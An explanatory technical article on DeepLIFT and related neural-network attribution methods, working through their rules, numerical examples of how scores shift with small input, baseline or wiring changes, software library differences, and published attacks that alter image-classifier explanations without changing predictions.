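# How robust DeepLIFT and related attribution methods are, and whether their explanations can be trusted

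## How DeepLIFT assigns credit to inputs

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image or the letters of a DNA sequence, into one or more numbers, such as a score for each class the image might belong to. It does this through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the values it receives. Most units then apply a nonlinear function to that sum. Training sets the weights, of which there may be millions, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why the network classified a particular image as a cat.

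An attribution gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a letter, a score for how much it contributed to one output of the model. The score is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Users mostly view attributions as heatmaps over the input. DeepLIFT is one of several methods for computing them. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) described an early version, and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) replaced it with the version that most people now call DeepLIFT.

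### Why the gradient is not enough

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. It is an obvious candidate for a score, and software libraries compute it quickly because training already relies on it, but it doesn't measure how much the feature contributed to the output. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model in which the capital after ten years equals 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an investor should put the next dollar into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the right contributions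 here. This product, called "gradient times input", is the simplest attribution method that compares whole contributions.

It stops working once the model flattens out. Shrikumar and colleagues use a tiny network with two inputs, i₁ and i₂:

h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂)

y = 1 − h

The function max(0, z), called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. The output y grows with the sum of the inputs until that sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At i₁ = i₂ = 1 the sum is already above 1, so both gradients are zero, and so is gradient times input. Switching off one input does not change the output either, because the other input is enough to hold y at 1. But y would be 0 if both inputs were zero, so these methods give no credit to two inputs that together account for the whole output, a failure known as the saturation problem.

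### Baseline, difference and multiplier

DeepLIFT gets around saturation by taking a large step instead of an infinitesimal one. The user picks a second input, the baseline, against which the method compares the actual input (Shrikumar and colleagues call it the reference), and runs it through the network once. Every unit then has two values, t on the actual input and t⁰ on the baseline, and a difference from baseline, Δt = t − t⁰. If t is the output to be explained and C(xᵢ, t) is the contribution of feature xᵢ, DeepLIFT requires that

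C(x₁, t) + C(x₂, t) + … + C(xₙ, t) = Δt

DeepLIFT's attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property is called summation-to-delta, or completeness in much of the later literature. The scores account only for the difference between the two outputs, so they depend on which baseline the user chose. Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-zero image for handwritten digits, since zero is the background there. For DNA they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or an average over several shuffled copies of the sequence.

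To get from the output back to the inputs the method needs one more quantity. The multiplier of a unit x with respect to a target t is the contribution divided by the unit's difference from its baseline value:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

This is close in spirit to a partial derivative, with a finite step in place of a vanishing one, and multipliers obey a chain rule of the same shape. If x feeds into units y₁, y₂ and so on, which in turn feed into z, then

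m(x, z) = m(x, y₁) · m(y₁, z) + m(x, y₂) · m(y₂, z) + …

DeepLIFT therefore only needs the multiplier of each unit with respect to its immediate successors. One backward pass through the network chains these multipliers, and multiplying each feature's resulting multiplier by its Δx gives its score.

In the saturation example, the baseline is (0, 0), and z = 1 − i₁ − i₂ is the value that enters the ReLU. At the baseline, z = 1, h = 1 and y = 0. At the actual input, (1, 1), z = −1, h = 0 and y = 1. The differences are therefore Δz = −2, Δh = −1 and Δy = 1. The multiplier from i₁ to z is the weight, −1. From z to h it is Δh/Δz = 0.5, and from h to y it is −1. The product of the three is 0.5, and multiplying it by Δi₁ = 1 gives i₁ a score of 0.5. i₂ gets the same score, and the two scores add up to Δy = 1. An ordinary gradient computation would follow the same steps but use 0 at the ReLU instead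 of 0.5.

### Linear, Rescale and RevealCancel

That calculation used two of DeepLIFT's three rules. The Linear rule covers weighted sums. If y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, b is the same for both inputs and cancels, so Δy = Σ wᵢΔxᵢ. The contribution of xᵢ is wᵢΔxᵢ, and its multiplier is wᵢ.

The Rescale rule covers nonlinear functions with one input, such as the ReLU or the sigmoid (an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1). For y = f(x) it passes credit through by the ratio of output difference to input difference:

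m(x, y) = Δy / Δx

If a function f has a single input, summation-to-delta requires that input's contribution to equal the entire change in output, Δy. When Δx is close to zero, the ratio Δy/Δx becomes numerically unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the derivative of f instead.

There is still some freedom, however, in how the total splits up. The value entering a nonlinear unit is a sum, and some of its terms went up relative to the baseline while others went down. Write Δx⁺ for the sum of the positive changes and Δx⁻ for the sum of the negative ones. The Rescale rule gives both parts the same multiplier, which can hide an input altogether when the parts cancel. Shrikumar and colleagues show this on a network that computes the smaller of two numbers as

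min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂)

Let i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero for both. The ReLU receives 3 − 1 = 2 and outputs 2, so the Rescale multiplier is 1. Through the ReLU, i₁ contributes 3 and i₂ contributes −1. The formula subtracts the ReLU's output from i₁, so i₁ scores 3 − 3 = 0 and i₂, the smaller input, gets all the credit with a score of 0 − (−1) = 1.

The RevealCancel rule treats the positive and the negative part separately. It measures the effect of each part twice, once on its own and once with the other part already present, and takes the average:

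Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

The multipliers are Δy⁺/Δx⁺ for the positive part and Δy⁻/Δx⁻ for the negative part. In the example, Δx⁺ = 3 and Δx⁻ = −1. The positive part gets ½(3 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2.5, and the negative part gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 3) = −0.5. After the subtraction, i₁ gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and i₂ gets −(−0.5) = 0.5, so the two inputs receive equal credit.

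Removing either number reduces the minimum to zero, which supports splitting the credit evenly. But only the smaller number affects the output when it changes slightly, which counts against an even split. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) discuss the same function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". That seems right. Two reasonable definitions of credit disagree even for a function this simple, which is a reason to be wary of claims about *the* correct attribution.

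The choice of rule depends on the network. RevealCancel can give credit to changes that never pushed a unit over its threshold, and when those changes are noise, the scores become noisy too. Shrikumar and colleagues saw this with simulated DNA. They inserted the binding patterns of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, into random sequences of 200 letters and trained a network to tell, among other things, whether both patterns were present. When they used Rescale on every layer, DeepLIFT occasionally missed TAL1 in sequences that contained both patterns. Using RevealCancel on the last, fully connected layer fixed this, but using it on every layer gave noisier scores than keeping Rescale on the earlier, convolutional layers, which detect patterns. On handwritten digits, however, using Rescale on some of the layers made the results worse.

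Classifiers usually end in a sigmoid or a softmax, which turns raw scores (logits) into probabilities that cannot rise above 1. This limit can distort a feature's contribution to the probability. Suppose the output is a sigmoid of x₁ + x₂, with both baselines at zero, where the output is 0.5. If x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, the output rises to about 1, and x₁ gets credit for the whole increase of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets 0.25, although x₁ is as strong as before. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore compute contributions to the logit instead. With a softmax, they also subtract each feature's average contribution over all classes, so a feature that contributes equally to every class gets zero.

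### The relatives of DeepLIFT

Several other methods do much the same job, and results about one of them often carry over to the others.

Gradient times input multiplies the ordinary gradient at the actual input by the input. It needs no explicit baseline, though multiplying by the input amounts to comparing it with zero.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value and distributes it backward layer by layer. It splits each unit's share among the units in the layer below in proportion to their weighted activations. Basic LRP has no baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues proved in their 2016 preprint that LRP reduces to gradient times input for networks with piecewise linear nonlinearities, such as the ReLU, provided the proportions include the constant terms.

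Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input. For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integrated gradients scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), as DeepLIFT's do. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so each input gets 0.5, the same as with DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients takes more computing time because a computer has to approximate the integral by a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations were usually enough, while DeepLIFT needs a single backward pass.

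DeepSHAP links DeepLIFT to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. To compute a feature's Shapley value, one switches the features from baseline to actual value one at a time, records how much the output changes when that feature is switched, and averages this change over all possible orders. Images have too many possible orders for an exact computation, and Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, describe DeepSHAP as combining comparison with a baseline and approximate Shapley values. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, class a Shapley variant of this kind with methods that average over several baselines so that no single baseline dominates the result.

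Ancona and colleagues found a common form for most of this family. They proved that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule equals (x − x′) multiplied by a modified gradient. The modification is small. One runs the usual backward pass, but at each nonlinearity f, where z is the incoming value and z′ its baseline value, one replaces the derivative f′(z) with

[f(z) − f(z′)] / (z − z′)

LRP replaces the activation function's derivative with f(z)/z and multiplies the result by the input x alone. This formulation makes the methods easy to program and compare.

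| Method | Factor at a nonlinearity | Scores in the saturation example | Scores for min(3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| LRP | f(z)/z | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | [f(z) − f(z′)]/(z − z′) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | separate ratios for positive and negative parts | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | f′(z), with the whole gradient averaged along the line | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |

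The common form shows when the methods coincide. If all nonlinearities are ReLUs, f(z)/z equals the derivative, so LRP is the same as gradient times input. DeepLIFT is the same as LRP if the network has no constant terms, its nonlinearities satisfy f(0) = 0 and the baseline input is zero, because every unit's baseline value is then zero. A ReLU network with no constant terms and a zero baseline meets both sets of conditions, so all three methods give the same map. Integrated gradients also gives that map, because scaling the input up from zero never switches a unit on or off. In a linear model, all of these methods agree. Agreement between two methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right, since they are mathematically equivalent on some networks.

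Outside these cases, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can give different attributions. DeepLIFT averages the gradient at each nonlinearity separately and then multiplies the averages, whereas integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network. The results can differ because the product of averages is generally not equal to the average of the product. Ancona and colleagues compared the two methods on classifiers of digits, photographs and film reviews, and found that DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients well in most cases, especially for simple models.

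The modified-gradient version of DeepLIFT that Ancona and colleagues analysed failed on an LSTM, a type of network for sequences in which units multiply each other's values. Their example is ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). With x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and a zero baseline, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the modified gradient gives each input a score of 1, so the scores add up to twice the actual change. The 2016 DeepLIFT preprint contained a rule for products that gives each factor half of the joint effect, which would score each input 0.5 here, but Ancona and colleagues analysed the method without that rule.

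Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Because DeepLIFT works through the units one at a time, its scores can depend on how a network is wired and not only on what it computes. They give two networks,

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)),

which have the same output for every possible input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a zero baseline, the Rescale rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 on one network and 2 and −1 on the other. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 on both. Whether this counts against DeepLIFT depends on what one wants to explain. Someone who cares only about the relation between input and output should find it disturbing, since two training runs could arrive at the same function by different weights and get different explanations. Someone who wants to know what happens inside the network could reply that different wiring deserves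 a different account. But then one would want evidence that the scores track the inner workings, and summation-to-delta, which holds on both networks, does not provide it.

### Where DeepLIFT is in use

DeepLIFT has been used mainly in genomics from the start. A network learns to predict from a stretch of DNA whether, say, a certain protein will bind there. Biologists want to know which letters the prediction depends on, because those letters may be the binding site. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, list DeepLIFT among the most common attribution methods in the field.

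They also looked at how researchers use such methods, using a language model to extract details from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. In 86% of the papers, researchers relied on a single interpretability method. Nearly half of the papers validated the explanations by visual inspection, and only 2.81% reported checking them with laboratory experiments. These figures cover all interpretability methods, not just DeepLIFT, but they show how heavily researchers may rely on a single unchecked attribution map.

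DeepLIFT is also still being applied to new kinds of models and explanations. Kakati and Puhan, in a preprint not yet peer reviewed, extend its rules to VMamba, a family of vision models with many multiplications between units. In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) use DeepLIFT or integrated gradients to project "concepts" (units in a late layer of an image classifier) back onto the pixels. They can prove that the concepts they select suffice for the prediction, but the proof covers only the late layer, so the user has to trust DeepLIFT for the step from there to the pixels.

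### Robustness and faithfulness

"Trust" can refer to an attribution's robustness or its faithfulness. Robustness is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. If adding invisible noise to a scan produces a quite different heatmap but the same diagnosis, a radiologist has reason to doubt that the heatmaps are useful. Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model computes. A sensible-looking heatmap that highlights a lesion is unfaithful if the model relied on a label in the corner of the image.

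An attribution is faithful if it reflects how the model makes its prediction, even if it doesn't match the underlying biology. Zhou and colleagues are right to test separately whether explanations fit the model and whether they fit known biology, because a network may predict protein binding from the overall mix of letters in a region. A faithful attribution would then highlight letters that have nothing to do with the binding site. Kakati and Puhan's own method satisfies summation-to-delta to within rounding error, but they treat this property as a constraint on the attributions' total that does not by itself imply faithfulness.

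An attribution method can also have either robustness or faithfulness without the other. If a model's computation changes abruptly between two neighbouring inputs, a faithful attribution has to change with it and will not be robust. It is easier to construct a method that is robust but not faithful, such as one that returns the same bright disc in the middle of the image for every input and every network. No change to the input can alter this map, so it is perfectly robust, but it contains no information about the model. Scaling the disc so that its values add up to the output difference would even make it satisfy summation-to-delta.

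## Why small changes can move the scores: worked examples

Shrikumar and colleagues built their small network for min(i₁, i₂) to show that the Rescale rule can hide an input. The same network also shows how attributions jump when two inputs are nearly equal. It computes

h = i₁ − i₂

o = i₁ − max(0, h)

If m is the multiplier of the ReLU, chaining the multipliers gives these Rescale scores:

score of i₁ = (1 − m) · Δi₁

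score of i₂ = m · Δi₂

So m decides how the two inputs share the credit. If m is 0, i₁ gets everything, and if m is 1, i₂ does.

### Two nearly equal inputs

With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1.00, 1.01), h = −0.01, the ReLU outputs 0 on both the baseline and the input, and m = 0. The scores are 1.00 for i₁ and 0 for i₂. Raising i₁ by 0.01 and lowering i₂ by 0.01 gives (1.01, 1.00), where h = 0.01, the ReLU outputs 0.01, and m = 1. The scores are now 0 for i₁ and 1.00 for i₂, although the final output is 1.00 for both inputs.

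| Method | Scores at (1.00, 1.01) | Scores at (1.01, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00 and 0 | 0 and 1.00 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.00 and 0 | 0 and 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 and 0 | 0 and 1.00 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

The jump does not shrink as the gap between the inputs gets smaller. The scores still swap completely with 1.000 and 1.001, so there is no upper limit on how much they can change per unit of change in the input.

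The integrated gradients scores flip because the straight line from (0, 0) to each input never crosses the diagonal i₁ = i₂, where the network changes its behaviour. The line to the first input lies entirely on the side where only i₁ affects the output, and the line to the second lies entirely on the other side. The gradient is constant along each line, so averaging it doesn't prevent the flip.

RevealCancel's scores do not flip, because the rule also counts the effect each part would have alone. At (1.00, 1.01), the positive part raises the ReLU's output by 1.00 on its own and by 0 when the negative part is already present, which averages 0.50. At (1.01, 1.00), the two effects are 1.01 and 0.01, which average 0.51. Subtracting each average from the corresponding value of i₁ gives 0.50 at both points.

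In both cases the scores correctly identify the smaller input, which Sundararajan and colleagues call the "critical variable", so the flip isn't a calculation error. But someone who sees only the scores would conclude that one input produced the whole output, and after a change in the second decimal place would conclude that the other input did. That is a poor description of a function that is large only when both inputs are large. RevealCancel gives a steadier description, but its scores no longer show which input is currently limiting the output.

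### How fast the multiplier can change

The Rescale multiplier of a ReLU, with h as the incoming value and h₀ as its baseline value, is

m = [max(0, h) − max(0, h₀)] / (h − h₀)

The ReLU has slope 0 below zero and slope 1 above it, so m is the share of the interval between h₀ and h that lies above zero. It is 1 if both values are positive, 0 if both are negative, and between 0 and 1 if they have opposite signs.

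This explains the jump. When h₀ = 0, the interval starts exactly at the threshold and lies entirely on one side of it, so m can only be 0 or 1. When h₀ is negative, m stays at 0 until h reaches zero and then rises gradually:

m = h / (h + |h₀|) for h > 0

Its slope is |h₀| / (h + |h₀|)². The slope is largest just above h = 0, where it equals 1/|h₀|. A positive h₀ gives the mirror image, with the steepest slope just below zero. The Rescale multiplier is therefore continuous in h unless h₀ = 0, and its steepest slope is 1/|h₀|. Shrikumar and colleagues do not state this bound, but it follows from their rule.

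With h₀ = −10, the multiplier can change by at most 0.1 when h changes by 1. With h₀ = −0.01, the multiplier's steepest slope is 100, so it is still continuous but in practice behaves almost like a jump. Multiplying the change in the multiplier by a feature's own term in the sum, wᵢΔxᵢ, gives the effect on that feature's score. A feature with a large term can therefore gain or lose a lot of credit even when the sum h barely moves.

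The ordinary gradient of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at h = 0 whatever the baseline, and gradient times input jumps with it. Rescale is more stable than the gradient when h₀ is well away from zero, but not when h₀ is zero. In a ReLU network with no constant terms and a zero baseline, h₀ is zero at every unit. This is one of the cases in which Rescale and gradient times input give identical maps, so Rescale has every jump that the gradient has.

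Deeper networks have many such units. Ancona and colleagues showed that a feature's Rescale score is a sum of contributions over all paths from the feature to the output, with each contribution scaled by the multipliers of the nonlinear units along its path. When one unit's multiplier jumps, the contribution of every path through that unit changes. Some of these changes may cancel, so a jump at one unit does not always change the heatmap, but the rule does not guarantee that they cancel.

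Shrikumar and colleagues presented DeepLIFT as a cure for jumps. Their example is a single ReLU with a constant term of −10:

y = max(0, x − 10)

At x slightly below 10, gradient times input gives x a score of 0. At x = 10 + ε, for a tiny positive ε, it gives x a score of 10 + ε, and the constant term must get −10 for the scores to sum to the output. With a baseline of 0, DeepLIFT gives x a score of ε, exactly the change in the output. Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that using differences from the baseline lets the method "avoid discontinuities caused by bias terms", where a bias term is a constant like the −10 here.

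In simulated DNA, as a stretch of sequence matched a protein's binding pattern more closely, the scores from gradient times input rose suddenly at one match strength and then hardly distinguished good matches from excellent ones. Scores from DeepLIFT and integrated gradients rose more gradually. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which Shrikumar and colleagues took as a sign that saturation and threshold problems are uncommon there.

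The claim is right for a unit with one input. The input's score is m · Δh, which equals the unit's change in output, and that is continuous for a ReLU. It stays continuous even when h₀ = 0, because m then jumps where Δh is zero. With several inputs, only the total is continuous. In the min network, Δh is the sum of two terms, 1.00 and −1.01, so it can pass through zero while both terms are still large. Each term is multiplied by m, so when m jumps, the credit for each input jumps too, while the sum of the two contributions to the ReLU hardly changes.

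The claim is defensible if read narrowly, since the constant −10 puts h₀ at −10, well away from the dangerous value, and the min network has no constant term. But Shrikumar and colleagues also say more generally that DeepLIFT avoids artifacts from discontinuous gradients, and the min network from their own paper is a counterexample.

### Moving only the baseline

Swapping h and h₀ leaves the multiplier m unchanged, so a small change in the baseline can matter as much as a small change in the input.

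If the input stays at (1.00, 1.01) and the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (0.05, 0), the output at the baseline is still 0, so the scores must still add up to 1.00. But h₀ is now 0.05. The interval from 0.05 down to −0.01 is 0.06 long, and 0.05 of it lies above zero, so m = 5/6. The score of i₁ is 1/6 · 0.95, or about 0.16, and the score of i₂ is 5/6 · 1.01, or about 0.84. Most of the credit has moved from i₁ to i₂, although the input and output are the same.

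| Baseline | h₀ | Rescale scores at (1.00, 1.01) | Rescale scores at (1.01, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 and 0 | 0 and 1.00 |
| (0, 0.05) | −0.05 | 1.00 and 0 | 0.84 and 0.16 |
| (0.05, 0) | 0.05 | 0.16 and 0.84 | 0 and 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0 and 1.00 |

Integrated gradients gives these same scores throughout, because this network has only one nonlinearity and the ReLU is active on a fraction m of the line from baseline to input. RevealCancel's scores vary much less. With the baseline at (0.05, 0) and the input at (1.00, 1.01), they are 0.475 and 0.525.

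Moving the baseline further from the diagonal makes the Rescale scores more robust to changes in the input (last row). But the scores are stable there because this choice of baseline gives i₂ nearly all the credit on both sides of the diagonal, even at (1.00, 1.01), where i₁ limits the output.

Averaging the scores over several baselines is a milder remedy. With baselines (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05), the average scores are about 0.58 and 0.42 at the first input, and 0.42 and 0.58 at the second. The ranking still flips, but each score changes by only 0.16.

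### The same function in a different network

Rescale scores can also change when only the wiring does. The two equivalent networks from Sundararajan and colleagues show why:

A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks' inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then the outer ReLU outputs 0 in both. Both outputs rise from 0 at the zero baseline to 1 at (3, 1).

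In network A, the inner ReLUs have multiplier 1. The outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1, and half of that interval lies above zero, so the outer ReLU has multiplier 0.5. The scores are 3 · 0.5 = 1.5 and −1 · 0.5 = −0.5.

In network B, the input to the ReLU on x₁ − 1 goes from −1 to 2 and its output goes from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU's input goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The scores are 3 · 2/3 · 1 = 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

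The multiplier of 1 in network B does not reflect what happens between the baseline and the input, because Rescale compares only these two end points. If both inputs grow in proportion from the baseline to (3, 1), the value entering the outer ReLU first falls to −1/3, because x₂ takes effect before x₁ passes its threshold of 1. The outer ReLU is therefore inactive for the first half of the path. Integrated gradients follows the whole path and so gives 1.5 and −0.5 on both networks.

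The wiring also affects robustness. In network A, the outer ReLU has a baseline value of −1, so its multiplier can't change faster than h does. In network B its baseline value is 0, so the multiplier jumps. Increasing x₂ until the output reaches zero shows the difference:

| Input | Output | Rescale scores, network A | Rescale scores, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
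| (3, 1.99) | 0.01 | 0.03 and −0.02 | 2 and −1.99 |
| (3, 2.01) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Between the last two rows, the scores on network A shrink to zero along with the output, while the scores on network B jump from about 2 and −2 to zero. The two networks compute the same function and have the same baseline, so Rescale's robustness depends on how a network computes a function, not just on the function itself.

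RevealCancel happens to give 1.5 and −0.5 on both networks, but it has the same weakness on other networks. Suppose one unit computes u = a − b, the next computes y = max(0, u + p − q), and all baselines are zero. With p = 3 and q = 1, RevealCancel gives a and b scores of 4.18 and −4.17 at a = 5.01, b = 5.00. At a = 5.00, b = 5.01, the scores are 2.50 and −2.51, although the output has only moved from 2.01 to 1.99. The scores jump because RevealCancel assigns the whole of u to either the positive or the negative part of the next sum, depending on the sign of Δu. When that sign changes, the large opposing contributions of a and b move from one multiplier to the other. If the two sums are merged into a single unit, the jump disappears, and a scores 3.13 at the first input and 3.12 at the second.

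DeepLIFT lacks a property called implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, and they require an attribution method to give identical attributions for such networks. The gradient meets this requirement because it depends only on the function the network computes.

They argue that DeepLIFT fails it because finite differences don't obey the chain rule. The formula they print doesn't quite show this. For a single chain of quantities, the differences in the middle cancel and the two sides are equal. The failure occurs only when several inputs meet inside the network, as x₁ and x₂ do in network B. The credit can jump under the same condition.

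Sundararajan and colleagues raise the problem that two training runs can arrive at the same function with different weights. They also appeal to the definition of an attribution, which assigns credit for an output to the inputs without referring to the implementation.

An engineer who wants to remove or edit units may still prefer a method whose scores depend on how the network is built. The requirement also applies only to networks that agree on every possible input. Two image classifiers might agree on every real photograph but differ on half-darkened ones. Integrated gradients with a black baseline could then explain the same photograph differently for each classifier, because the line it follows from the black image to the photograph passes through darkened versions.

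An implementation-invariant method isn't necessarily robust. The gradient and integrated gradients are both invariant, yet their scores flip on the min network. Invariance also doesn't single out one correct answer, since the Shapley value is invariant too but splits the credit for the minimum evenly.

### What the software computes

Most people use DeepLIFT through a software library, so it matters which rules the library applies. Captum, a library for PyTorch models, supports only the Rescale rule, according to its *DeepLift* documentation, with RevealCancel planned for a later release. If the user doesn't supply a baseline, Captum uses zero.

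SHAP, a library for Shapley-based explanations, offers DeepSHAP under the name DeepExplainer, which its documentation describes as averaging over many background samples that serve as baselines. An older copy of SHAP's *deep_tf.py*, the version for TensorFlow models, contains a note that it does not use RevealCancel for ReLUs. RevealCancel is the rule that deals with failures like the one on the minimum. The README of the original DeepLIFT code, in a copy on GitLink, recommends libraries like SHAP because they can handle more types of network, but warns that none of those it lists supports RevealCancel. One exception is the R package innsight, documented by bips-hb, which offers both Rescale and RevealCancel.

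Most users are therefore working with Rescale, the version whose scores flip on the min network. But the result also depends on how the programmer wrote the minimum. Captum's source code applies the Rescale ratio to a ReLU, but for PyTorch's built-in minimum function it averages each input's effect over both orders of switching the inputs on. Working through the code by hand for the input (1.00, 1.01), the scores are 1.00 and 0 with a ReLU, and 0.50 and 0.50 with the built-in function. The older SHAP code makes the same distinction. PyHealth, a library for medical models, uses Rescale for activation functions that act on one value at a time and ordinary gradients for other operations.

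When the two inputs are equal, the credit depends on an arbitrary choice about how to write the minimum. At (1.00, 1.00), h and h₀ are both zero, so the ratio is undefined and Captum replaces it with the derivative of the ReLU, which its code sets to 0 at that point. All the credit then goes to i₁. If the programmer had written the minimum as i₂ − max(0, i₂ − i₁), all of it would go to i₂.

The libraries also differ when an input to a two-input operation, such as a product, is almost equal to its baseline value. The older SHAP code sets that input's multiplier to zero, while Captum uses the ordinary gradient. If the input is a hidden unit in which several features cancel out, a multiplier of zero gives those features no credit through that unit. Shrikumar and colleagues warned against this in their rule for weighted sums, and used half the weight for each part instead.

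A more common problem is that the software fails to apply its rules to a nonlinear operation. Captum originally attached its rules to modules, PyTorch's named building blocks, so it could miss an operation written as a plain function call. The current code intercepts many such calls, but not all. The genomics toolkit tangermeme has its own implementation, and its *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* compares the two on BPNet, a network that predicts protein binding from 2,114 letters of DNA. For the total amount of binding, tangermeme and Captum gave identical scores. For the binding profile along the sequence, the model needed a custom nonlinear layer, which tangermeme treated as linear. The sum of the scores then differed from the actual output difference by between 0.66 and 1.40. After the user split up the layer and registered its nonlinear part, the error fell to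 about one ten-millionth.

In this case summation-to-delta was a useful check, and tangermeme prints a warning when the sum is off. Captum can report the same error, but according to tangermeme, the reported figure is misleading if the user also applies a standard correction for DNA letters. Captum calculates the error after the correction, and it showed gaps of 2.3 to 3.8 for scores that were correct. Summation-to-delta also checks only the total, not how it is divided between the inputs. For the minimum of 1.00 and 1.01, the scores 1.00 and 0 pass the check, and so do 0.50 and 0.50.

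## Attacks that change the explanation but not the prediction

The networks in these examples have two inputs each and are simple enough to understand without DeepLIFT. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) asked whether the scores change as easily in trained image classifiers. Researchers already knew that tiny changes to an image can make a classifier give the wrong label. Ghorbani and colleagues call an explanation fragile if a change too small to see can alter it while the label stays the same. They attacked three attribution methods: the size of the gradient (the "simple gradient"), integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

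### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let x be the image, I(x) its attribution map and δ the change the attacker makes. The attacker looks for the δ that

maximises D(I(x), I(x + δ))

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and label(x + δ) = label(x)

D measures how different the two maps are. The bound ε applies to each pixel separately, so no single pixel stands out, but the attacker may change all of them at once. Ghorbani and colleagues mostly describe results for ε = 8, which is about 3% of the range, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

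The maps explain the logit of the predicted class. Before comparing them, Ghorbani and colleagues took the absolute value of every score and divided it by the sum over the whole image. Scaling an entire map up or down therefore doesn't affect the comparison, which depends only on each pixel's share of the total.

They tried three goals, each with its own D:

- The top-k attack takes the k highest-scored features of the original map and lowers their combined share of the credit.
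- The centre-of-mass attack treats the map as a set of weights on the image and moves their balance point as far as possible. Ghorbani and colleagues chose this goal because the balance point is often where a viewer looks.
- The targeted attack raises the combined share of a region that the attacker picked in advance.

At each step, the search computes the gradient of D with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel by 0.5 in the direction that increases D, and clips any pixel that is more than ε from its original value. These steps can change the label, so after 300 of them the search returns the image with the largest D among those that still have the original label.

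ReLU networks cause a difficulty here. To know how D changes with the pixels, one has to know how the map changes with them, and for a gradient map this depends on the network's second derivatives. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, and the search has no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the softplus function,

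softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

which is smooth and gets closer to the ReLU as β grows. They used it only to compute the steps, and then tested the altered images on the original ReLU network. With DeepLIFT the problem is milder, because a Rescale multiplier does vary with the input when a unit's value and its baseline value lie on opposite sides of zero.

### What happened to the maps

Ghorbani and colleagues ran their main experiment on SqueezeNet, a small classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, using 512 photographs that it classified correctly. They ran DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and integrated gradients with 100 gradient computations per map. The baseline for both methods was a uniform image with the average value of each colour channel. The team compared maps by top-1000 overlap and by rank correlation, which takes the whole ranking of the features into account.

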